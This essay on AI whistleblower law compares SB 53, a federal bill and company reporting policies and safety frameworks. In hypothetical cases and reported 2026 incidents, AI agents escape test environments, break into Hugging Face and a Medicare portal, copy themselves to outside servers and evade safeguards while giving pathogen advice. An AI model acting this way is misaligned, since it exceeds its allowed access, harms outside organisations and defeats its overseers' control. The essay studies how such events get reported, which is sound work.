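A requirement of proof would stop most people who know about a future danger from reporting it, because nobody can prove a disaster that has not happened. A standard of honest belief would protect too many disclosures. It would cover the engineer who misread the logs even if she had accused a named colleague of hiding the problem. Reasonable belief is the best of the three standards for disclosures outside the company, where a mistake can do more damage.

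SB 53 requires only good faith from an employee who uses a large developer's anonymous channel, but its protection, as OnLabor notes, depends on her having "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger. Suppose a security engineer sees what looks like a model copying itself to an outside server. She reports it through the channel without checking who owns the server, which is part of the company's own backup system. She has used the channel properly, but if her manager guesses who sent the report and demotes her, the company can argue that a minute's checking would have shown her mistake, and that she therefore had no reasonable cause.

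A company should want that report, because checking it takes a few minutes and a real escape could be very serious. Legislators could fix the mismatch by protecting any honest report made through the channel and keeping the stricter test for reports to the authorities.

### A small chance of many deaths, or a few certain ones

An employee may also be reasonably sure of a probability without knowing whether it is high enough. Imagine two warnings about harm next month. According to the first, an AI system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would kill 10,000 people. According to the second, a fault in another system will certainly kill 20. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives 100 expected deaths for the first and 20 for the second.

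| | 1% chance of 10,000 deaths | 20 certain deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected deaths** | 100 | 20 |
| **Most likely outcome** | Nobody dies | 20 people die |
| **More "substantial"?** | Yes, judged by the possible harm | No, but still clearly substantial |
| **More "specific"?** | No, because the harm is unlikely | Yes |
| **Large enough for SB 53?** | Yes, if a 1% risk is "material" | No, unless more than 30 others are seriously injured |

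The *Chambers* factors favour the second warning. A danger must be both substantial and specific, and a huge possible harm does not automatically make up for a low likelihood. A court could therefore protect an employee who warns of 20 deaths but not one whose warning involves five times as many expected deaths, while SB 53 could produce the opposite result.

Expected deaths can't be the only test either. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people also gives 8,000 expected deaths, and an employee could get that figure by making up the probability. The source of the 1% should matter a lot. If engineers tested 1,000 copies of a valve and 10 failed, the estimate is well supported and is about a particular part, but if an employee chose 1% because it felt about right, the warning is close to speculation. The Federal Circuit's phrase "speculative or improbable" covers both poor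 support and low probability, but a danger can be improbable without being speculative.

Well-supported small risks should also be taken seriously because they add up. If companies release 100 models, and each independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. If one employee warned about each model, a court that considered each warning alone and called it improbable would protect none of the 100 employees.

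### The pathogen and the escaped agent

In Case C the possible harm is clearly substantial. The evaluator will find it harder to show that the danger is specific, because a disaster would require someone to want a pathogen, obtain materials, follow the model's advice and succeed. She can strengthen her warning by describing the particular model, the steps it explained correctly, the safeguards it evaded and the planned release date. *Johnston* and the Senate's cooling-system example help her, since neither requires an accident to have happened. *Herman* is the company's best precedent, because the danger still depends on what someone does later.

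The disagreement between 1% and 10% should not defeat her claim. If trained evaluators hold both views after seeing the same results, a disinterested observer could reasonably hold either. Whether even 10% is likely enough is harder to settle, and the cases set no minimum. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that disputed estimates and uncertain timing may make a substantial and specific danger from AI difficult to prove. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill would probably not cover "highly speculative future harms".

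The federal bill's clause on the company's response also makes her case harder. The company tested the model, heard both estimates and chose the lower one, and it would call that an appropriate response. She would have a better argument if it had released the model without any new safeguards or had kept the higher estimate from the people who approved the release. Under New York's law, she would not need to discuss the response.

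In Case D the event has already happened, so the employee can describe it precisely. But the *Chambers* court gave weight to harm that had already occurred, and the agent injured nobody, so her case depends on what the escape shows about the risk of another. If the company plans to run the same agent tomorrow in the same faulty test environment, she has a good argument. If it has repaired the fault, told the affected organisations and stopped the tests, harm is less likely and the company has probably responded appropriately.

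She might not have to show a "substantial and specific danger" under the federal bill. The agent's entry into outside systems may have broken federal computer access law, although that law generally requires intent and it is unclear whose intent would count. If the gap the agent used could also let an outsider steal the model, she could report it as a security vulnerability without proving danger to the public.

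An employee who warns of an escape before it happens, when the warning is most useful, has a weaker claim to legal protection than one who reports it afterwards. Someone who had warned of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face a week early would have had to persuade a court that the danger was not speculative.

### Protecting any disclosure that makes catastrophe less likely

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a proposal that would address this problem by changing what the employee must believe. The law would protect her if she reasonably believed that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident, whether that probability was 1% or 10%, so both groups of evaluators in Case C could speak. If a report to the authorities cut the risk of 10,000 deaths from 1% to 0.9%, it would save an expected 10 lives.

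The proposal also discourages careless disclosures. It would probably protect an evaluator who gave the test results to a competent agency, but not one who published the method for making the pathogen.

The test's main weakness is that it sets no minimum for how much a disclosure must reduce the risk of catastrophe. An employee could argue that almost any disclosure about safety makes catastrophe slightly less likely, perhaps by putting pressure on managers. She might even claim that giving a model's design to a rival company would help because the rival is more careful. Bullock and Arnold's worry about employees passing secrets to competitors would then become serious.

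She would also have to predict what other people will do with her information. If no agency has the power to stop a release, a report may change nothing, and the company could say that her belief was unreasonable. De George similarly required strong evidence that going public would prevent the harm, but he applied this test to the duty to speak, not to permission to speak. It seems wrong for an employee to lose protection because the government is poorly prepared to act on her warning.

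The test covers only catastrophe, so someone would still have to define that term. It could work as an addition to the existing standard, but it would protect too much unless the law required a material reduction in risk, evidence for the underlying danger, and a recipient with a duty of secrecy.

### False alarms and missed warnings

The right level of certainty depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is correct, *L* the loss if nobody acts on it, and *F* the cost of investigating a false alarm. If an investigation would prevent the harm, then investigating is worthwhile on average when:

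*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

Suppose a false alarm costs $10 million in staff time and delay, while the disaster would cost $10 billion. The break-even probability is then about 0.1%, so society could accept roughly 1,000 false alarms for every correct warning.

A real agency that received 999 mistaken reports might read the next one carelessly, so each false alarm makes a missed warning more likely. Investigations do not always prevent the harm, which raises the break-even point. Some mistaken reports also harm particular people, such as a manager wrongly accused of concealing a test result. These are good reasons to require evidence, but not to require that the disaster be probable.

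Protecting an employee is also a much smaller step than acting on her warning. A regulator might need strong evidence before it blocks a product, whereas a court that protects her decides only that she may keep her job after raising the question. It therefore makes sense to protect disclosures at a lower probability of harm than would justify stopping a release.

Missed warnings are especially harmful where companies have few duties to report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that frontier developers do not have to report the specifics of a catastrophic risk, or update their assessment when they discover a new one. An employee may then be the only source of that information.

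### A number or an open standard?

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow wrote in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide much of what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an "excessive speed" is a standard. Rules take more effort to write, because someone must work out the answer in advance. Standards take more effort to use, because people have to predict how a court will rule and the court has to settle the question in each case.

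Kaplow concludes that rules are worth the effort when the same situation arises often, because one decision then covers thousands of cases. Standards suit situations that are rare and varied, as warnings about AI disasters are. Legislators in 2025 could hardly have listed every way a model might hurt people, and the list in SB 53 leaves out the teenagers in Case B. A court applying the open phrase could at least consider them, because their injuries have already happened and the employee can describe exactly how they happened.

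But Kaplow also considers how well people can learn what the law requires before they act, and the phrase "substantial and specific danger" makes that difficult. A company can pay lawyers to estimate its chances in court. An employee with most of her savings in unvested equity may have a week to decide, and she would learn from *Chambers* that two officials can read the same sentence and disagree. If uncertainty keeps her silent, a broad standard may produce fewer warnings than a narrow rule she can trust.

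Court decisions gradually make a standard more predictable. Gitau and colleagues rely on this when they defend the federal phrase, which has three decades of case law behind it. Those cases help somewhat, but they concern roads, missiles and prisons, so an AI employee would have to argue by analogy. The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" has no such case law.

SB 53 sets a number for the size of the harm, but a court would still have to interpret "material", so this uncertainty remains. A better rule would keep the open standard and add a short list of events that always qualify. The list might include a model leaving its test environment without permission, or a company misreporting the result of a safety test. The employee in Case D could then find her situation on the list before she spoke. The evaluator in Case C would still have to rely on the open standard, because her warning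 depends on an estimate that her colleagues dispute.

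## The company as judge of what is serious

Courts usually interpret "substantial and specific danger" long after an employee has spoken. By then, her company has judged the same danger several times. Its lawyers wrote the confidentiality agreement. Its reporting policy defines which worries staff may raise and with whom, and its reviewers decide which reports go to senior leaders. Its published safety framework describes how much harm it treats as severe. After an incident, the company is also the first to decide whether the law requires it to tell anyone.

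The evaluator in Case C faces all of these before her case reaches a judge. Her contract makes the test result confidential, the reporting policy sends her to a compliance team, and the team can decide that the people who approved the release have already heard her argument. If the framework allows a release despite a disputed 10% estimate, the company also breaks no promise by going ahead with it. People outside the company may never see the two estimates.

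### A framework the company writes and the state enforces

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Violations carry civil penalties, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. But each company chooses the wording of its own framework, so it partly defines what counts as a violation that its employees can report.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, shows how much the wording matters. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. If managers released such a model anyway, an employee could point to a broken commitment. But OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from external experts, so releasing a model without that input would not break a commitment. Even the firm commitment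 leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement, because the company decides whether a model has reached a risk tier by weighing all the evidence together. A company in Case C with the same wording could give the 10% estimate little weight and still comply.

Some safety promises are not in the enforceable document. OpenAI sets out its own approach to the gravest risks in a separate Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond current law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy for what it considers best practice. An employee who finds that her company has ignored the voluntary document may have no breach of SB 53 to report. She would have a better case if the company had also publicly claimed to be following it, since the Act bans misleading statements about how a developer manages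 catastrophic risk.

The company can also change the enforceable text. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates and helps decide which are needed. A board committee oversees material changes, and the company publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. This prevents a quiet rewrite after a breach, but a company can still drop an inconvenient commitment for the next model.

### What OpenAI lets its staff raise

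OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 sets a very low threshold for speaking up inside the company (OpenAI, 2026). It defines an "AI safety concern" as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. The examples include biased outputs, privacy violations, weak safeguards against misuse, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. The policy does not require a minimum number of victims or a breach of law.

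The previous version, OpenAI (2024), was much narrower. It listed AI safety among the subjects staff could raise, but only where someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. If an engineer thought a lawful launch was reckless, the policy classed this as a "business or policy" concern and directed her to the team responsible for the subject, which might be the team that had planned the launch.

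| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI safety reports covered** | Breaches of law, regulation or company policy | Any good-faith concern about a risk of harm |
| **Who handles an objection to a lawful launch** | The team responsible for the subject | Compliance, with subject matter experts |
| **Outside bodies staff may approach** | Agencies that enforce laws | The same agencies, Congress, and other bodies authorised to receive reports |
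| **Deadlines** | None | For misconduct reports, a reply within 2 business days and an update within 30 days |

OpenAI's new policy defines "good faith" as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs further attention, and treats only knowingly false or misleading reports as bad faith. An engineer who misreads her logs and honestly reports a danger that isn't there is not acting in bad faith, but she may not meet the definition of good faith, which requires her belief to be reasonable as well as sincere.

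All four test cases would qualify as safety concerns if they arose at OpenAI. The compliance team then reviews the report to determine whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. The team may send the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the report concerns a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have already considered.

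So the review tests how managers reached a decision more than whether the decision was safe. In Case C, managers would probably pass if they held a proper meeting, heard both estimates and accepted the 1% figure. The review could do more good in Case D, because the people in charge of the test environment may not know that an agent got out.

OpenAI states that this review of safety concerns is not a formal investigation. It does formally investigate reports of misconduct, using interviews and documents to reach a finding. It counts an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct but lists simple noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. An employee who doesn't know whether a colleague skipped a test deliberately therefore can't predict which process her report will go through.

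AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new text the most comprehensive from any frontier company. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. It found that the company had significantly or partially addressed eight of them, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. AIWI still found no way for employees to appeal an outcome they disagree with, no assurance that the compliance team is independent of the legal department and executives, and no indication of whether the subject matter experts come from inside or outside the company.

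The promise not to retaliate may be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no legal rights unless it explicitly grants them and the employment contract does not disclaim them. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Using the company's preferred channel therefore doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation. The figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going outside, however, since most employees probably start with their managers.

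### Low threshold inside, high threshold outside

OpenAI's staff may take a concern to regulators, law enforcement agencies, Congress or another outside authority at any time, without telling the company first. OpenAI names the California Attorney General's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". As written, this policy protects more reports than SB 53 does, because the company promises not to punish a good-faith report even when the danger falls far below 50 deaths.

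The policy treats disclosure to journalists differently. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct, and asks staff to report misconduct by colleagues. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it still forbids current and former employees to do except in a legally protected disclosure, citing the technology's importance to national security as one reason. Under the policy, then, most staff may not take confidential evidence to a newspaper, however serious the harm.

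An appendix for the European Union makes an exception because EU law requires one. Public disclosure may be protected there if, for example, the authorities failed to act in time or the employee reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin may therefore have a defence that a colleague in San Francisco would lack for disclosing the same document.

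A company can reasonably want to hear every worry and still want few of them in the press. When it advertises that staff can raise "any" safety concern, it guarantees only that someone at the company will consider the concern, but an outsider may assume that serious concerns will reach the public.

### What other companies disclose about their rules

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and grades companies on safety, asked about these policies in a 2025 survey that included 16 questions on whistleblowing, mostly multiple choice. The published answers cover OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company Z.ai, though Z.ai declined to complete the whistleblowing section.

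One question was which of five kinds of concern the company's policy explicitly covered: breaches of law, breaches of the company's safety framework, credible dangers that break no policy, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements about AI to outsiders. In the answers the Future of Life Institute published, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ticked all five, and OpenAI ticked all but misleading statements. xAI appears to have ticked only breaches of law, so its policy would exclude the evaluator in Case C unless she could identify such a breach.

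Another question was whether any employment or exit agreements contained confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they had clauses limiting public disclosure, but that staff could speak freely inside the company and to regulators. Anthropic appears to have said it had no such restrictions, and xAI seems to have left the question blank.

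The companies supplied these descriptions themselves, and some are generous. The survey asked whether the policy explicitly protects disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "full" protection but noted that its policy covers disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law, which leaves out journalists. Google DeepMind answered that it had a public whistleblowing policy and cited Google's code of conduct. The Future of Life Institute, however, concluded in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy.

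Anthropic has since published a policy, but AIWI explains that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) promises anonymous reporting, prompt investigation, and quarterly updates to the board. Staff can report to someone other than the officer who runs the policy, and a report about that officer's conduct must reach a board member. Anthropic also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop employees from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists. This promise concerns criticism, so it does not allow employees to publish confidential test results.

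AIWI reported in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation, and it applies to contractors as well as employees. Meta's code mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the Future of Life Institute could not find. xAI has said publicly that employees can take concerns about "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies. If xAI means "imminent" literally, this statement would allow the evaluator in Case C to go to an agency only shortly before the release or after it.

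Unpublished policies make it hard for a candidate to compare employers before signing a confidentiality agreement. The Information reports that one unnamed company sent a cease-and-desist letter in response to AIWI's campaign to get these policies published.

### How much harm counts as severe?

A company's reporting policy determines what staff can raise, while its safety framework sets out the dangers it promises to test for and act on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies that had published one. The companies' definitions of severe harm differ from one another and from the law.

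The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses numerical thresholds far above SB 53's. Anthropic avoids numbers and says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, names areas of danger. xAI's December 2025 framework included the statutory definition but was not limited to it (xAI, 2025). xAI has since replaced it with a framework effective from 30 June (xAI, 2026).

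| Framework | Harm it is meant to address |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Preparedness Framework** | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| **OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework** | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident |
| **Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy** | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |
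| **Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework** | "Severe, large-scale outcomes" from chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| **xAI, December 2025 framework** | Malicious use and loss of control, including catastrophic risk under SB 53 |

Suppose an employee learns that a model could cause an industrial accident that kills 500 people. That is ten times the death toll SB 53 requires, but too few deaths to count under the Preparedness Framework and far short of an existential threat. If she told her managers that the danger was catastrophic, they could disagree in good conscience because their framework defines the word differently.

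OpenAI also screens dangers by type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as relevant under the Preparedness Framework only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability makes sense for a testing programme, since a company cannot set a limit on something it cannot measure, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an employee may speak, because her warning may be that nobody knows how to measure the danger.

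A company can set a high bar in its framework and still address risks that fall below it. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic says something similar about its usage policy and its research on social effects. The definitions do harm only if someone uses them for another purpose, such as judging whether an employee had a good enough reason to take a concern outside the company.

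### The conflict of interest

A company that judges a warning about its own product has a financial stake in the answer. Delaying a release costs revenue and may give competitors the lead. The managers who decide and the compliance staff who review the report may hold equity. When two careful estimates differ tenfold, as in Case C, even honest people who would profit from the release have a reason to find the lower one more persuasive.

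The employee who raises the concern often holds equity too, and a delay could reduce its value. Her warning then goes against her financial interest, which makes it somewhat more credible, an advantage her colleagues' reassurance doesn't have.

The company also controls the evidence. It chooses which tests to run, who reads the results and what to remove before publication. Anthropic limits this power by sharing unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. It also promises an outside review when a model is highly capable and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. But only models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress count as highly capable, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets that threshold.

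Companies can redefine their terms as well. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A year later, OpenAI brought "harmful manipulation" back in the framework it wrote for regulators, though it calls its approach exploratory. Anthropic had committed to keeping its models' risks at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it turned some of those standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. After changes like these, conduct that an employee might once have reported as a broken commitment may no longer break one.

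Anthropic defended its change with the serious argument that if a careful company pauses alone, it may leave the field to careless ones. Outsiders can assess that argument because Anthropic published both versions. Publication also lets them see when the company's definitions change, though it does not remove the conflict of interest.

A company can later use its internal review of a concern against the employee who raised it. If Congress passed the AI bill, including its clause on failure to respond appropriately, a record that Compliance had considered her concern would help the company's defence, even if the review had been superficial.

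### What the company can judge better

The best argument for letting the company judge is that a test result means little without context. An outsider who reads that a model gave correct advice on growing a pathogen may not know that the testers had switched off its safeguards, or that the advice failed at a later step. OpenAI makes this point in explaining why staff should first raise safety concerns through ordinary discussions. Many alarming results have an innocent explanation, and the people who ran the test can often find it in an afternoon.

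This is a good reason to let the company answer before anyone else acts, but not to give it the final decision, because an official can ask for the same context. The argument is also weaker when insiders disagree with each other, as in Case C, where both groups of evaluators know how the test worked.

According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose proprietary information. A model's design can be worth billions of dollars, and a competitor that obtained it could keep it. But this objection applies mostly to disclosures to competitors and the public. It is much weaker against a confidential report to the Attorney General, as Katyal's argument about restricting recipients showed.

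Security-sensitive information raises a harder problem, because a full account of the failure in Case D might teach other people how to get an agent out of a test environment, and the method in Case C could help someone kill. Company experts are often the best people to identify which details are dangerous, but they could advise on what to withhold without also deciding whether the remaining facts are serious enough to report.

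The last argument is that leaks discourage candour. Engineers who expect their internal messages to appear in a newspaper will write fewer of them, and a safety team that stops recording its doubts will make worse decisions. OpenAI asks staff to accept that a decision made in good faith after real debate is not wrong merely because they disagree with it. That request is fair, and it is why a company should be able to discipline someone who leaks every argument they lose. But people also keep quiet when they expect an objection to damage their careers. A company that wants candid debate therefore also has to protect employees who object, and outsiders cannot see how often it does.

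In its policy, Anthropic says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably governance by third parties, who would decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic offers its own judgement partly because those institutions do not yet exist.

### What companies told investors about 1,901 incidents

Little direct evidence shows how companies judge employees' warnings, because those warnings are confidential. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines a related judgement by listed companies about which AI risks to disclose to investors. US securities law requires a company to disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Harm to other people therefore matters under this test only when it is also likely to harm the company.

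The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They could match 1,901 incidents to filings from both before and after the event. They sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and checked whether the company involved in each incident had ever disclosed that type of risk.

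For 950 incidents, or half, the company had not disclosed the relevant type of risk. Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false outputs and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to news media. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, already covered the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

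Chance does not explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29% of the harms to society appeared to have been disclosed in advance, compared with 1% in the actual data. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents.

Discrimination and privacy fell in between, with more than half of incidents undisclosed. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that people harmed in these ways can sometimes complain or sue, which makes the harm a financial risk for the company. This fits Case A, where rejected applicants could bring a claim if they learned what had happened. Case B is less encouraging, because Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely failed to disclose the risks of people relying unsafely on their chatbots.

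The study does not show that companies hid anything illegally, because filings exist to inform investors and a company that left out a harm to society may have applied the legal test correctly. The study excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they are privately held. The databases depend on press coverage, and AI models did most of the coding, though their results closely matched a human coder's on samples. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

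Still, the pattern fits the conflict-of-interest argument. When companies judge importance by its effect on themselves, they discuss failures of their own systems and mostly omit harms that cost them nothing. A company deciding whether an employee's concern is "serious" faces the same incentives, even though it has no duty to think like an investor. The study also supports fines and lawsuits as a partial remedy, because they can make a harm to outsiders expensive enough for the company to take seriously.

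### Two incidents that tested OpenAI's disclosure

Events in 2026 show what happens when a private company must decide whether to disclose a failure. The first was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that closely resembles Case D. The news outlet CNA reported in September that no general US law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour of this kind before it causes concrete harm.

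According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage, the agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published its account in late August, alongside reports by the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI's record here is mixed. It did not conceal something it had known for months, and it gave outsiders enough access to write their own reports. But the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first, even though the agents were running on OpenAI's systems. A company cannot disclose what it has not detected, so its monitoring limits its judgement of what is serious. If the agents had reached an organisation with weaker security, it is possible that nobody outside OpenAI would have learned of the incident.

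Anthropic later reported that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. That disclosure counts in favour of company judgement, since no general federal rule required it. But CNA reports that outside researchers have identified further incidents allegedly involving OpenAI-linked agents. If those allegations are correct, OpenAI either did not know about the incidents or had chosen not to publish them yet.

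The second test involved access to a portal of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it on 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks. Some delay is reasonable while investigators establish what happened and close the security gap, but the company largely controls how long that takes.

The existing deadlines might not have applied. SB 53's 15-day deadline usually does not cover an agent that evades control without injuring anyone. OpenAI itself analyses, under its framework, whether an incident meets the legal criteria for reporting. Federal securities rules require only listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident, within four business days of deciding that it is material. Data breach laws could apply if the access exposed personal information.

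OpenAI's policy allowed an employee who knew about the Medicare access in August to tell an outside authority the same day, without waiting for the company to decide or notifying anyone at work. If she reasonably believed that the access broke the law, California's general whistleblower statute would have protected her report to a government agency. If she thought the access was dangerous but lawful, and could not connect it to a catastrophe, she would have had to rely mainly on OpenAI's promise not to retaliate.

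## Employees, authorities and courts as judges

An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the Medicare access would have had to decide that it was serious enough without knowing whether a court would agree.

Most whistleblower laws divide the decision about whether a danger justifies disclosure among three parties. A legislature sets the threshold, the employee decides before disclosing whether the facts meet it, and a court reviews that decision if the company retaliates. In Case C, California's legislature has defined catastrophic risk, the evaluator must decide whether her test results meet the definition, and a judge may later decide whether she had reasonable cause to think so.

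Under whistleblower laws, an engineer applies a definition of catastrophe that other people wrote, and she risks her job if a judge thinks she applied it unreasonably. Separating these acts settles part of the argument over who should decide, because the laws already meet the objection that engineers should not define catastrophe for everyone else.

An authority that receives an employee's report must then make its own decision about the danger. Independent experts can advise the employee before she reports, but they don't make any of the decisions.

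| Judge | What it knows | Its interests | What its mistakes cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legislature** | Past harms and expert forecasts, but not the particular case | Votes, and pressure from companies and campaigners | Similar cases keep going wrong until legislators amend the law |
| **Employee** | The particular facts, though seldom the whole picture | Her job, equity and conscience; sometimes a grudge | A false alarm can hurt colleagues and leak secrets; silence can let the harm happen |
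| **Authority** | What she reports, and what it can make the company hand over | Its legal duties, budget and reputation | It may ignore a true warning or obstruct a harmless product |
| **Court** | Evidence from both sides, often years later | Little stake in the result | An employee who was right loses her job for good, and others stay silent |
| **Independent expert** | The field, but only the facts she can share | Reputation, and perhaps work for AI companies | False reassurance or needless alarm |

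Legislators set the threshold before any particular danger appears, so they know the least about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It advises policymakers to plan for changing both what a threshold measures and its value. SB 53 only partly follows this advice. It requires yearly recommendations on which developers to cover, but no similar review of the 50-victim threshold.

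### Does a right to disclose give employees too much power?

The employee's role is the most controversial, because she usually acts alone. In June 2024, the "right to warn" letter asked AI companies, among other things, not to punish staff who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly replied that whistleblower protections must exist in some form, but he thought this one would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement" (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI #8*).

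Achiam argued that confidential information from these companies could itself be dangerous. He also said that staff had always been free to warn about AI in public as long as they kept the company's secrets, and that the letter endangered this understanding. He argued that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might later sabotage a launch. He thought a request to discuss risk without confidential material would have been enough. Android Authority (2024) reports that OpenAI had a similar security concern, that disclosures could reach "bad actors".

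Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed about the meetings. She wrote that colleagues had invited her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, even though they knew she might delay the product, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her example is encouraging, but it involves objections raised inside the company, which don't breach confidentiality, so it doesn't show that colleagues would trust someone who might take their documents to a newspaper.

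Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, replied that the public cannot tell whether a company is keeping its voluntary safety commitments. An employee who sees it break one may have nobody to tell except the company. Two other signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, explained that they wanted the threat of publication to push companies into creating a trusted procedure for such concerns, so that employees would not need to go public.

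Zvi takes a position between the two sides. He thinks the letter's demands fell well short of carte blanche, but that its promise about confidential information would do more harm than good. He would rather rely on individuals to break confidentiality only when the stakes are extreme and then accept the consequences, although he thinks companies should at least not sue or blacklist them. The prospect of losing a job would deter frivolous disclosures, but it deters people according to how much they can afford to lose, which has little to do with the quality of their evidence. It might silence a junior researcher with strong evidence and a mortgage without deterring a wealthy colleague whose case is weak.

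Achiam's objection is strongest against a right to publish. If an evaluator in Case C posted the method for making the pathogen, no later ruling could undo the disclosure. The objection is much weaker against SB 53 or the federal bill, which require a reasonable belief and protect only reports to listed recipients. Under either, the employee's decision is not final, because an official can investigate her claim and a judge can find that she had no good basis for it.

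A court cannot review the judgement of a source it cannot identify. AIWI has documented six named whistleblowers in AI and technology and 16 anonymous cases, and says that over the past year anonymous reports through journalists far outnumbered public ones. Weak legal protection may therefore give individuals more unreviewed power, by pushing those who do speak to go to the press anonymously.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI casts some doubt on Achiam's claim that keeping secrets was the only condition on speaking freely. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo about the company's weak defences against espionage and sent it to the board after a major security incident, and that he received an official warning for it. OpenAI later dismissed him, citing a document he had shared with outside researchers, from which he says he had removed the confidential material. He also says the company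 told him he would have received a warning instead of being dismissed if he had not sent the security memo. Zvi stresses that this is one side of the story, though OpenAI had not publicly responded more than a week after Aschenbrenner told it. If the account is accurate, raising a concern with the company's own board contributed to his dismissal.

### What AI staff know about their options

A law that relies on employees to apply a threshold works only if they know it exists and trust their own reading of the facts. On The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode, AIWI's founder Karl Koch gave early results from an anonymous survey of staff at leading AI companies:

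- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
- 55% worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that it existed.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None were confident that the government would understand their concern or act on it.

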